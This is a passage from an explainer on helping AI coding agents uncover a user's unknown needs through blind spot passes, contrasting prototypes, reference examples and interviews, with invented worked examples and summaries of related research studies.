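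Anthropic recommends this technique to people working in a part of the code that is new to them, or in an unfamiliar field such as design. They may not know which questions to ask, what a good result looks like, what others have already tried or where the work tends to go wrong. Anthropic gives no measurements of how well the technique works. The closest experiments tested Co-STORM and PROPER, two research systems that do something related.

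### The steps of a blind spot pass

The user begins by saying who they are, what they want to do and how much they know about it, because the explanation they need depends on this background. For example, a newcomer to the login code may first need to hear how it stores passwords, which someone who wrote half of the code does not need to be told.

Next, the user tells the agent where relevant knowledge might be. Shihipar describes an agent that reads the relevant module, then perhaps searches recent code changes and the team's Slack messages, and he sometimes tells it where to look. Change history and old discussions matter because an abandoned attempt often leaves no trace in the finished code. The agent can search only what it has access to, so a user who remembers an argument about the old system should say where it took place or paste it in.

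In the request itself, Shihipar likes to use the literal words "blind spot pass" and "unknown unknowns", and he also asks the agent to help him write a better prompt. He does not compare this wording with others. It also makes sense to ask the agent to change nothing yet, and to say where each item came from and how it would change the request.

Anthropic's account goes straight from the agent's answer to the improved prompt, but the user should first check the important items in the answer, meaning those that would change the prompt if true. If the user copies an agent's mistake into the prompt, it will look like a known known.

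Finally, the user rewrites the request, adding confirmed facts as statements or limits. Some items become decisions that the user must make or explicitly leave open. Occasionally the user learns from this process that the job is unnecessary, as it would be if the accounting program could read invoices directly from the database.

### Adding a login provider

Anthropic's first example is a programmer who has to add an authentication provider to a codebase and knows nothing about its login modules. An authentication provider is an outside service that confirms a user's identity, such as the one behind a "Sign in with Google" button. The details below are invented, except for Microsoft's advice about email addresses.

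Suppose the accounting program already accepts Google accounts and the developer has to add Microsoft ones. The first request might be:

> Add a "Sign in with Microsoft" button next to the Google one.

An agent could do this by copying the Google code, and the button would work when the developer tried it. A blind spot pass would start differently:

> I have to add Microsoft sign-in. I joined last autumn and know the invoice pages well, but I have never opened the login code or used Microsoft's identity service. Do a blind spot pass on the login module, its change history and the security channel in our chat, and tell me my unknown unknowns. For each one, give me the source and tell me how I should change my request. Don't edit anything yet.

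The agent returns nine items. Five are ordinary good practice, such as writing tests and keeping secret keys out of the code. The developer checks the other four.

*Four items from an invented blind spot pass, with the result of checking each one*

| What the agent reports | Its source | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The program recognises returning users by email address, which Microsoft advises against because addresses can change | The login module and Microsoft's documentation | Correct on both points |
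| A colleague started the same job two years ago and gave up, because the mobile app could not handle Microsoft's sign-in page | A branch of the code that nobody merged | Correct, but the company has since dropped the mobile app |
| Anyone who can approve payments must pass a second login step | A message in the security channel | Correct, and the head of security says it covers outside providers too |
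| A nightly script signs out users of any provider it does not recognise | The clean-up script | Wrong: the script removes only expired sessions |

The email address is the item that could do real damage. If the program trusts the address, somebody might set up a Microsoft account carrying a customer's address and open that customer's invoices. The developer's own trial of the button would never have revealed this. The request now becomes:

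> Add sign-in with Microsoft accounts alongside Google sign-in, so that customers whose employers use Microsoft need no separate password. Recognise returning users by Microsoft's permanent account identifier, never by email address. Attach a Microsoft login to an existing account only if the person is already signed in to that account. People who can approve payments must still pass the second login step. Show me any database change before you run it. You may reuse code from the abandoned branch. I have not decided whether a customer's administrator should be able to switch off Microsoft sign-in, so make that option easy to add later.

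The agent's list did not include the question about administrators. The developer thought of it while reading about the second login step, and it is now a known unknown.

### Colour grading, and when to ask for a lesson

The same request works outside programming, where it becomes a request for teaching. Shihipar used Claude Code to edit the launch video for Claude Fable 5 from start to finish, though he did not know video editing. He knew the model could transcribe and cut video by writing code, but was unsure how accurately. So he asked it to explain how transcription software works and whether it would let him cut out the "ums" and long pauses. He also had the agent build a trial video to find out whether on-screen graphics could stay in sync with his words.

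The muted picture was harder. It needed colour grading, the adjustment of colour and contrast in finished footage. Shihipar found that he could not choose among the agent's variations, so he asked for a lesson to help him give better instructions.

Before asking for variations, a user can find out which of the two approaches to take by comparing two finished examples of what they want, such as two published launch videos, and trying to choose the one that suits the purpose better. If they can choose confidently, even if they can't explain why, they have an unknown known, and several prototypes should bring it out. If they have no idea which is better, they need the lesson first.

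A user's confidence in a choice is enough only when the right answer depends entirely on their preference, as it does when the family chooses a hotel. The developer might happily pick the neatest of four login designs, but that would be a mistake if the design identifies people by email address. Colour grading depends partly on preference. Skin has to look like skin and neighbouring shots have to match, but the filmmaker decides how warm the picture should be. An agent can also combine a lesson with options. It might show one frame graded well and badly and explain the difference, after which a set of variations would be more useful to the user.

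### Why people miss what is missing

A person who doesn't understand a subject has trouble asking about it. The information scientist Nicholas Belkin and two colleagues made this the basis of a theory of information retrieval in 1980. They argued that people look for information when they notice something wrong or incomplete in what they know, an "anomalous state of knowledge", but generally can't specify what would fix it. In *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) criticize most AI systems for still assuming that users can state their needs in advance. Belkin's theory supports the first step of a blind spot pass, because a user who doesn't know what to ask can still describe their situation.

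Belkin's searcher notices that something is wrong, but a person with an unknown unknown may not. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses the economist Israel Kirzner's distinction between successful search, which produces information a person knew they lacked, and discovery, the realisation "that one had overlooked something in fact readily available". The withdrawn export is a case for discovery, because it was in the project's history but the developer had no reason to look there.

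One might hope that an incomplete list would at least look incomplete to an expert. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree in their experiment with experienced mechanics had seven:

- insufficient battery charge
- the starting system
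- the ignition system
- the fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

One group of mechanics saw this tree, imagined 100 cars that would not start, and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. If the second group had fully noticed the omission, it should have added all the cars that the first group assigned to those three branches to "all other problems". It added only about half. So if the first group had assigned 40 cars to the missing branches, the second group would have put about 20 of them under "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the branches it could still see.

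People who were not mechanics missed considerably more than mechanics did, so expertise helped, but it did not come close to removing the effect. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference, whereas splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Because these results compare groups with each other, they show that the shape of a list changes people's judgement, regardless of which group was closer to the truth about cars.

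Psychologists have proposed three explanations for this effect. People may fail to think of a cause that the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust, fairly reasonably, that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three, partly by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Failure to think of the causes was the main explanation, and uncertainty about categories also contributed, but trust did not explain the effect.

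If that is right, telling users to be more suspicious of their own requests will achieve less than showing them the missing item. It also suggests asking the agent to go through named areas, such as security, earlier attempts, stored data and the people affected, because "anything else?" is a catch-all, roughly as "all other problems" was for the mechanics. This extrapolates from estimates about cars, and a language model may not share the weakness. But the user reading its answer does, so a list of seven blind spots will look complete to them even if an eighth is missing.

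### Co-STORM

Co-STORM, which Jiang and colleagues built on GPT-4o in 2024, is meant to show people things they would not have thought to search for. The user names a topic, watches several simulated experts discuss it, and can join in at any time. For the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3, the experts might be a geneticist, a molecular biologist and an AI specialist. They take turns asking questions or answering them from a web search. The system arranges the findings in a diagram and can write them up as a report.

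Left to themselves, the experts tended to repeat one another and drift into details. The designers therefore added a moderator, which steps in after two answers in a row and asks a question based on material that the system has found but nobody has used. It ranks each piece of material *i* by this score, where *t* is the topic, *q* is the question whose search turned up the material, and cos measures how similar two texts are:

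cos(*i*, *t*)^α × (1 − cos(*i*, *q*))^(1−α)

The score is high for material that is close to the topic but far from the question. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two criteria equal weight. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 to the topic and 0.9 to the question would score about 0.28, while one with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 would score about 0.69. The moderator's question would therefore be about the second passage, even though that passage is further from the topic.

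Twenty volunteers tried the system. Half compared it with Google Search and half with a chatbot that searched the web before each answer. Each person researched two topics from the same field, one with each tool, and the order varied. They then rated both tools from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded one person in the chatbot group whose session had no record.

*Average ratings that Jiang and colleagues report. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two tools were really equal.*

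| Quality rated | Google Search | Co-STORM | p | Chatbot | Co-STORM | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.90 | 4.00 | 0.758 | 3.89 | 4.22 | 0.081 |
| Breadth | 3.60 | 4.10 | 0.096 | 3.11 | 4.22 | 0.013 |
| Depth | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.081 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 0.069 |
| Serendipity | 2.70 | 3.90 | 0.030 | 2.78 | 3.78 | 0.009 |

Co-STORM clearly beat both the search engine and the chatbot only on serendipity, meaning useful surprise, which is the rating closest to discovering unknown unknowns. Overall, seven of ten participants preferred Co-STORM to the search engine, and seven of nine preferred it to the chatbot. Four participants said the chatbot was better at following instructions with a clear target.

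The ratings measure how people felt right after reading, not whether the surprises were important or led anyone to do better work. The tools used for comparison were also from 2024 and waited for the user to ask. A current agent explicitly told to look for blind spots would be a tougher comparison.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues ran versions of the system with simulated users and had a language model score the reports. Removing the moderator lowered the depth score from 3.77 to 3.41, while cutting the experts to one left it unchanged, which hints that the moderator made the difference. A user can easily ask an ordinary agent for something similar, namely what it found while researching the question but left out of the answer.

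### PROPER

*PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPER, a system that points out users' blind spots without being asked. An ordinary model first drafts an answer to the user's query. A second model then lists considerations that both the query and the draft missed. It learned to do this from past exchanges in which GPT-5 had labelled the points the user raised and the points the answer covered. A selection step keeps a fixed number of the new considerations and penalises repetition, and a last step works them into the draft.

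The researchers tried this with two small models, Llama and Qwen, each with about eight billion parameters, on medical questions, programming problems and online shopping. GPT-5 compared the answers and scored them from 0 to 5. It picked PROPER's answers over those of the same small model used alone in 75 to 93 per cent of cases. On medical questions, the average score with Llama rose from 2.19 to 3.86. Prompting the small models to criticise and revise their own answers helped much less.

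Both versions of PROPER beat GPT-4, a much larger but already old model, on medicine and shopping. On programming, the Llama version lost about two-thirds of its comparisons, and the Qwen version won narrowly. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to how tightly programming problems are specified, which leaves less for a proactive system to add. Most requests to a coding agent are specified far more loosely than a contest problem, so the result is probably weak evidence about the login example.

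GPT-5, not a human, judged all of these answers. It also produced the training labels, so PROPER may have learned to mention what GPT-5 scores highly. The scoring instructions rewarded well-judged proactive advice, which PROPER is designed to give. Because the evaluation involved no users, it could not establish that the added considerations were new to anyone.

One of the printed examples shows why the choice of judge matters. A person with type 1 diabetes asked what would happen if they caught coronavirus. PROPER's answer covered vaccination, precautions, the risk of severe illness and other conditions that raise it, and GPT-5, the judge, rated it best. GPT-4's answer was narrower and more reassuring, but it was the only one of the three to mention ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, and the possible need for more insulin. A patient might well have found this information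 more useful than advice to avoid crowds.

Kaur and colleagues argue that the gain comes from careful selection rather than length. When they weakened the settings that control which considerations the system picks and how varied they must be, scores on medical questions fell, from 4.00 to 3.70 with Llama. They report the same pattern for shopping, but their figures show scores rising there, from 3.96 to 4.17 with Llama. This experiment therefore doesn't settle whether choosing a few good items works better than adding more.

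### Steering the user too early

An agent that raises new considerations also influences what the user thinks about next. If the answer to the developer's blind spot pass opens with a comparison of three software libraries for Microsoft sign-in, the developer may spend the morning comparing libraries and never ask how the program recognises returning users. Someone who asks for a blind spot pass doesn't know the subject well enough to push back against a poor framing.

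Kaur, Lyu and Shah turn this worry into a general argument about proactive agents. They distinguish an agent's *commitment* (how far its action shapes or closes off what can happen next) from its *epistemic legitimacy* (whether it understands the situation well enough to justify the action). An agent may act decisively if it understands the situation well, and otherwise it may still explore and ask questions. The problem is strong commitment combined with poor understanding, which they think current training encourages because it rewards agents more reliably for finishing tasks than for holding back.

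Kaur, Lyu and Shah borrow part of their argument from research on initiative at work. In that research, an employee has a core of fixed duties, surrounded by a zone where initiative is welcome because colleagues can correct the mistakes. Beyond that zone, initiative becomes overreach. Employees learn where the boundary lies from how the people around them react. Agents mostly lack such signals, so Kaur, Lyu and Shah want them to keep their interventions reversible whenever their understanding is weak.

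Other researchers see the difficulty mainly as one of timing and control, such as when an agent should interrupt and how much it may do unasked. Kaur, Lyu and Shah accept that these questions matter but think the first question is whether the agent understands enough to intervene at all. Their argument is hard to apply directly because the paper includes no experiment and leaves open how an agent could represent its own legitimacy, let alone measure it.

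A developer can follow the advice to stay reversible without such a measure. In a blind spot pass, this means asking for findings before recommendations and keeping the agent from editing the original code. The agent can still try things out on a throwaway copy. Building a rough version of the login there might expose a problem that reading the code alone would miss, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards.

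### Checking the answer

Many blind spot passes will return advice that fits any project, like the five items about tests and secret keys. The user can ask what each item would change in this request and drop any that would change nothing. How general an item sounds is a poor guide to whether it matters. Microsoft's warning about email addresses applies to every program that uses its accounts, but it mattered here because of how the company's own code worked.

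An agent may also report a hazard that doesn't exist, either because it invented the hazard or because it misread a file. Citing a source makes the error easier to catch but doesn't rule it out, since agents also cite documents that don't support their claims, as DR Tulu often did. The developer caught the error about the nightly script by opening the script. If the user can't read the code, a fresh session of the agent could look for evidence against the claim, preferably without seeing the first session's reasoning. When an agent reports that something doesn't exist, the user should ask where it searched and what it couldn't open. It may say "Nobody has tried this before" only because it had no access to the old chat channel.

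In a long list, a reader might miss an important item even if every item is true. The email problem could easily have been item eight of nine. It helps to ask the agent for the three items most likely to change the plan, ordered by how much harm ignoring them would do and how hard that harm would be to undo, with the others listed below in a line each. The user should still skim the others, because the agent ranks by what usually matters and may not know that this company's customers share email addresses. If two of the top three describe the same problem, the user should merge them, because people gave a branch of the fault tree too much weight when it was split.

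The hardest case is a user who cannot tell whether the answer is any good. Shihipar learned about colour grading from the same model that he then directed, so a mistake in the lesson could have passed into his instructions and then into the film. The best safeguard is a short conversation with somebody who knows the field, and the pass makes that conversation easier by giving the user three specific questions to ask. Without an expert, the user can test the lesson on a case where the right answer is already known, such as whether it explains what a professional did in a well-graded film. They can also check a result that they don't need expertise to observe. The developer may be unable to judge login code by reading it, but they can create a Microsoft test account, give it the email address of a second test user, sign in and see whose invoices appear.

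## Showing options to find preferences you would not write down

The parent planning the Lisbon trip could not describe the right hotel but could pick it out from photographs. Anthropic advises users in this position to have the agent make things for them to react to. These may be a list of ideas or *prototypes*, which are rough versions of the result that a user can look at or try before the real work starts.

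Lists suit decisions about what to do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a company loses customers soon after they sign up. The user asks the agent to search the code and propose ten places to intervene, from the easiest to the most ambitious, then says which ones appeal. Shihipar starts almost every coding session with this kind of exploration because it keeps him from setting the scope too narrowly or too widely. He finds that the agent often suggests valuable approaches he would have missed, but sometimes overlooks the broader context.

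### Why choosing is easier than describing

Choosing between options is easier than describing a preference, because people can compare what is in front of them instead of having to imagine the result and find words for it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question that fails because the user can't describe their preference. A user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels that the draft isn't right. The model asks what tone they want, and they don't know. They find a highly emotional version too much and a toned-down one too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want an essay that reveals something personal but restrains the emotion.

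Kim and colleagues express this formally. Let *I_t* be the set of wishes the user can state at turn *t*, and let *R(I_t)* be the more specific wishes they would adopt if the conversation brought them up. After the model's reply, the user can state:

I_(t+1) = I_t ∪ {w ∈ R(I_t) : the reply engages w}

A reply engages a wish if it asks directly about that wish or contains something that satisfies it. If a user wants a tone that is personal but restrained, the question "What tone do you want?" doesn't engage that wish. "Should it be personal but restrained?" would work as well as a draft in that tone, but asking it requires guessing the tone first. Showing a few contrasting drafts tests several guesses at once. Even a draft that misses can help, because people also narrow down what they want by seeing what they don't want.

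*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) compared two ways of learning people's preferences: written descriptions and choices between options. Twelve people wrote descriptions of the kinds of app screen they like, then chose one screen from each of eight pairs. For each of 20 new screens, a model generated 16 versions based on the written description. One program picked the version that best fitted the description, and another picked a version using the eight choices. The participants then compared these versions, along with screens that no program had picked, without knowing which was which. The versions picked from choices won 60.35 per cent of their comparisons, compared with 50.9 per cent for those picked from descriptions.

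The eight choices probably contributed less than this suggests, because the program that used them also drew on the judgements of 20 earlier participants, which the other program did not have. In a separate test, it predicted 61.12 per cent of a person's preferences before that person had made any choices and 62.05 per cent after eight, so most of its advantage could come from knowing what people in general like. The participants' behaviour is better evidence of what descriptions miss. Some who said they preferred minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier, and few people would think to write down that exception.

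### Four dashboards and the requirements they yield

One of Anthropic's sample prompts asks for a dashboard, admits that the user has no visual taste and doesn't know what is possible, and requests a web page with "4 wildly different design directions". The details below are fictional. The head of the accounts team wants a page that she can open every morning to see who has not paid, and she writes:

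> I need a page showing unpaid invoices, but I can't picture it. Put four very different designs on one web page. Use made-up data with some awkward cases, such as very old debts and a client with dozens of invoices. Nothing has to work yet. I will tell you what is wrong with each design, and then you can turn my comments into a list of requirements.

The designs use fake data and buttons that do nothing, so they take little work to make and are easy to throw away. Anthropic recommends doing this early because a small change to a specification can lead to very different code, and an agent may have trouble undoing earlier work. The fake data includes awkward cases because almost any layout looks tidy with five clients who owe one invoice each.

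*Invented reactions to four designs, with the requirements the agent drafts from them*

| Design | What she says | Draft requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large figures and charts on a dark background | "Impressive, but what do I do next? And why is everything red? Half of these are one day late." | No charts; red only for seriously late debts |
| A plain table, oldest invoice first | "I could work from this, but the top row is a £40 debt we gave up on two years ago." | Hide written-off debts; largest debts first |
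| A calendar of due dates | "Too busy. I do like seeing what should arrive before payday." | Show the total due before payday |
| A short written summary that names clients | "I wouldn't trust it without the invoices. But yes, I phone clients, not invoices." | One row per client, which opens to show the invoices |

She has to check the right-hand column, because the agent has interpreted her remarks. She never objected to charts, only to figures that gave her nothing to do. She does want the largest debts first, although she hadn't said so. Nobody has decided what "seriously late" means. After her corrections, the list reads:

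1. Show one row per client, with the largest total debt first. Opening a row shows the client's invoices.
2. Leave out debts the company has written off, but provide a way to see them.
3. Show how much money should arrive before the next payday.
4. Every figure or chart must lead to the clients behind it.
5. Use red only for seriously late debts. Not yet decided: how many days late that is.

Her comments about phoning clients and about the abandoned debt were unstated facts, not tastes, so mock-ups can sometimes bring out both.

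The final page takes something from each of the four designs. *LLMartini* (2025) studied people comparing answers from several language models and found that they typically browsed the answers, compared them and then combined them. When asked how many models they would want to compare, 63.16 per cent said three to five were enough, though they added that it depended on the task. Four designs is therefore a sensible default, but the study did not test whether four works better than two or eight.

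### Getting versions that differ

Showing options fails if they differ only superficially, such as the same page in four colours. Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, had 14 people redesign the Google and Apple health apps with Figma Make, a tool that turns written prompts into working interfaces. Participants' charts varied widely, but their features for talking to an AI tended to be familiar chat windows. Participants also often kept features they had not requested but the model had added. Bhat and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to distinguish what a participant wanted from what the model does by default.

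The head of accounts has the same problem, since she may want one row per client only because she saw it in a design. She can mark the requirements she first saw in a design, then drop any of those she wouldn't miss.

When you ask for "four different designs", you leave the model to choose what differs. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead generated each image for a different invented person with a life story and tastes. The resulting sets of images were more varied than a generic assistant's, according to both a software measure and human viewers. They were less varied than sets based on real people's preferences. Some of the 16 creative professionals who tried the system found directions they had not anticipated, but the invented people could be stereotypes.

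The agent could make one version of the dashboard for the person who chases debts, one for the finance director, and one for someone who checks it on a phone once a month. Making each version in a separate session would keep the earlier designs from influencing the later ones.

Users can also get stuck on what they see first, which designers call *fixation*. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used AI image generators had fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to the models as well as their users. A user can reduce the risk by writing down what the page is for before looking at any design, and by opening all four together. The user can also ask the agent what the four have in common and request a fifth that does not share it. For example, all four assume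 that the head of accounts will open a page, but she might prefer an email each morning.

Rough designs may help too. *Inkspire* (2025) cites earlier research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches. Since an agent can produce a polished page almost as easily as a rough one, the user may have to ask for plain grey boxes. These make sense while the user is deciding what the page should contain, but not when choosing a typeface and colours, which grey boxes don't show.

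### Several versions at once, or one after another

Many people would instead ask for one design, criticise it, and ask for another. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) compared the two approaches with 33 people who were not professional designers. Each made five prototype advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. The serial group received a critique after every prototype. The parallel group made three prototypes before receiving critiques of them, then made two more and received critiques of those. Both groups had the same amount of time and feedback. The researchers ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days and had magazine editors and advertising professionals rate them.

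*Average results that Dow and colleagues report*

| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million appearances of the final advertisement | 445.0 | 397.9 |
| Expert rating of the final advertisement, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity among one person's advertisements (lower means more varied) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The parallel group did better on every measure, but not by much. Its advertisements drew about 12 per cent more clicks, and the difference in expert ratings was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Previous design experience made a larger difference to the ratings (25.7 with experience, 21.0 without). The effect on morale was clearer. Eight of the 17 people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, and none of the 16 in the parallel group did.

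People whose prototypes varied more got neither more clicks nor higher ratings, and experienced participants outperformed novices even though their advertisements varied less. Dow and colleagues think the parallel group may have learned more about what makes an advertisement work by comparing several critiques side by side. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* also found greater success and wider exploration with parallel prototypes, although participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

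Participants in Dow's experiment made their own designs, whereas the head of accounts only reacts to mock-ups, so she may learn less from comparing them. Dow and colleagues also describe an earlier study that is closer to her situation. Prospective users who saw a single prototype held back harsh criticism because they didn't want to offend its designer, and they criticised more freely when they saw several. When an agent makes the mock-ups, there is no designer to offend, though users may still be polite to it out of habit. The finding applies more directly if she shows the mock-ups to her colleagues.

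In a test closer to the advice itself, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to offer options while a user's wishes were vague and to settle on a single draft once they became clear. Seventy-five people then wrote a story, a poem or an essay with the trained model, the original model, or the original model plus an instruction to help users discover what they wanted. Among those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the original with the instruction. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models was one person.

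The 72 per cent is more relevant to someone who can only write a prompt. These participants liked the options they received, but some complained that the model wasted time before starting. Some users of the trained model found its options "overwhelming" and "a bit standardised". For a short poem, people may prefer to see a draft and correct it. The case for options is stronger for tasks that take hours, but this study did not include any.

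### Whether a reaction reveals a preference or creates it

The head of accounts may have had no opinion about dashboards until she saw the four designs. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering a question, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

In one of these experiments, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. About half chose each. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher. Someone with a settled preference would have ranked the bets the same way both times. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amount they could win when they set a price,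 and on the chance of winning when they choose.

He also describes an experiment on two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose, perhaps because it gives them an easy reason.

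A choice among four mock-ups might therefore give too much weight to whatever stands out on a screen. Speed and accuracy don't show in a mock-up with fake data, though they may matter more to the head of accounts after a month of use. She can also test a preference by asking herself what she would give up for it, such as whether she would still want the payday total if it made the page take ten seconds to load.

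Some evidence suggests that people's reactions to designs are fairly stable. Peng and colleagues asked 13 participants to explain their earlier choices on pairs of screens that had split opinion almost evenly, and let them change their minds. Participants kept 92.7 per cent of their choices, but they could see what they had chosen before, which probably encouraged consistency. Kim and colleagues found a real reversal of preference in only 4 of their 75 conversations. But adopting a taste from the first draft and keeping it would not count as a reversal, so this does little to settle whether the preference existed beforehand.

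For a page that only she uses, it may not matter much, because a preference she formed on Tuesday and still holds the following week is good enough to build from. In a comparison Slovic borrows, helping people form preferences is more like architecture, where one builds something that can stand up, than archaeology. This is a reason to have her write down why she wants each requirement and reread the list a few days later.

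Who reacts to the options matters more when somebody else will use the result. Peng and colleagues had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two of them agreed on 62 per cent of the pairs, when chance would give 50. If the developer had reacted to the four dashboards on the accounts team's behalf, the requirements would have described the developer's preferences.

### Pointing at an existing example

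Sometimes an example of what the user wants already exists. Anthropic calls this a *reference* and recommends using one when the user lacks the vocabulary to describe what they want, or when describing it would take too long. A reference can be a picture or a document, but Anthropic considers source code the best kind, even if it is in a different programming language from the new work.

Anthropic's example is a library that limits how often a program contacts a server. When the server is too busy, the program waits and tries again, with longer waits after repeated failures. A user who asks for "sensible retries" has not said how long the first wait should be, how quickly the waits should grow, or when the program should give up. The library's code determines all of these, but a screenshot would show none of them. Even for something visual, a screenshot captures only one moment at one window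 size, while the code also determines what happens on a phone, when a list is empty, or when a name is too long for its box.

Code can do many things, so the user has to say which parts to copy. The library may also log every request, which would be a problem if the requests contain clients' bank details. The user can prevent this by writing "Copy the timing of the retries and the rule for giving up, but not the logging". The same applies outside programming. If the parent gives the agent the plan of last year's successful trip to Seville, the agent can't tell whether the family liked the slow pace, the late lunches or the price of the hotel.

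A mock-up can become a reference. Shihipar sometimes has the agent build a plain web page, then gives it that page to follow when building the working component. The head of accounts could do this with her corrected design, but she should attach her list of requirements. Otherwise, the agent might copy incidental details of the fake data, such as every client paying in pounds.

### When an example gets in the way

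In July 2026, the Claude Code team seemed to give the opposite advice. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the team had cut the product's system prompt by 80 per cent for its newest models. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model with every task. Shihipar said that removing examples had helped a great deal, because the model was more creative than the examples it was given. This surprised even him, since giving examples had long been standard advice.

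The two pieces of advice are consistent because an example makes the result more like itself. A user who gives the retry library as a reference has picked it for one job and wants the new code to behave the same way. An example in standing instructions also affects every later job, including those for which nobody would have chosen it. So the head of accounts shouldn't attach a picture of the old report when she asks for four different designs, but she should attach the chosen mock-up when she asks for the real page.

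The finding also depends on the model. Cat Wu, Shihipar's colleague, told Willison that older models still receive the full prompt, so examples may remain useful with older or smaller models. The team based the change on its own evaluations, and the interview includes no figures for how much it helped.

The team also cut prohibitions because, Shihipar said, a standing "do not" can contradict what a user later asks for and confuse the model. A limit written for one job is much less likely to do that, so the advice to state limits first still applies to single requests. Wu suggests looking for cases where a standing instruction would be wrong, since the model receives it every time. Her example was a rule to always test changes to the visible part of a program, which wastes effort when the change is a single word of text. By that test, "use red only for seriously late debts" belongs in the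 request for the dashboard, because as a standing instruction it might also remove the red from error messages.

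## Having the agent interview you

The agent could not learn from any photograph of a hotel that the grandmother in the Lisbon party cannot manage stairs. The user can bring out facts like this by asking for an *interview*, in which the agent asks questions before starting work. Anthropic puts this step after brainstorming and prototypes, when the user has a rough idea of the result but has probably left some details ambiguous.

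### Running the interview

Anthropic's sample prompt is a single sentence. It tells the agent to ask one question at a time about anything ambiguous, and to give priority to questions whose answers would change the architecture, which for a programmer means the basic structure of the program. The parent could expand it like this:

> Help me plan four days in Lisbon for five of us: two adults, my mother and two children aged six and nine. I have booked the flights, and we can spend £3,000 on everything else. None of us has been to Portugal. Before you plan anything, interview me. Look up what you can, and ask me about the rest one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the whole trip. If I don't know, suggest a default and carry on. Stop after ten questions, or sooner if the remaining answers would only change details. Then write a one-page summary that separates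 what I told you from what you assumed, so that I can correct it.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, the official advice for Claude Code, says to begin with a minimal prompt, whereas the field guide says to give the agent context about the problem. A prompt can do both by describing the situation in detail and including little about the solution. If the parent had sketched an itinerary, the agent might have asked only about that itinerary.

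An agent that asks one question at a time can use each answer to choose the next question. If nobody in the family wants to drive, it doesn't need to ask about parking or child seats. But you have to wait before every question, so it makes sense to let the agent group questions that don't depend on one another's answers.

The agent should ask the most consequential questions first, because people get tired and stop answering. When planning a family trip, for example, it should ask whether anyone has trouble walking before it asks whether they want breakfast at the hotel, because trouble walking affects the choice of district, the hotel and most of the sightseeing.

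Letting users say "I don't know" matters because a user who feels obliged to answer may make something up, which the agent will then treat as a known known. It is safer for the agent to choose a default and label it as one, since the user can see it in the summary and change it.

The stopping rule is there because an agent can always find another ambiguity. *Interview Driven Specification*, a guide to this way of working, reproduces a prompt by Shihipar that tells the agent to keep interviewing until the specification is complete, and warns that answering forty or more questions takes sustained attention. The prompt also tells the agent to avoid obvious questions. That may suit an expert who has already covered them, but it could backfire for the parent, because the agent might skip "Does anyone have trouble with stairs?", an obvious question whose answer would probably change the trip more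 than any other.

*Part of an invented interview about the Lisbon trip*

| Question | Answer | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone find hills, stairs or long walks difficult? | "My mother can't do stairs." | The hotel needs a lift, and the steepest districts drop out |
| Will you hire a car? | "I don't know." | The agent assumes no car and labels this as an assumption |
| Will all five passports be valid for three months after you leave? | "I had no idea that mattered." | The parent checks them that evening |

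The summary lets the user catch misunderstandings. Suppose the agent writes that the grandmother "cannot walk far", when she walks for miles on level ground. Without a correction, the family would spend much of its budget on taxis.

Anthropic recommends giving the finished specification to a fresh session, because a model's performance declines as its context fills up and the new session's context can be used entirely for the work. The new session won't have anything from the interview that the specification leaves out, which is another reason to read the specification carefully. According to Anthropic, the most useful specifications are self-contained. They list the files and interfaces involved and what is out of scope, and end with a check that the whole thing works. For the parent, the check might be that every hotel on the list has a lift and that the total is under £3,000.

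### How Claude Code learned to ask

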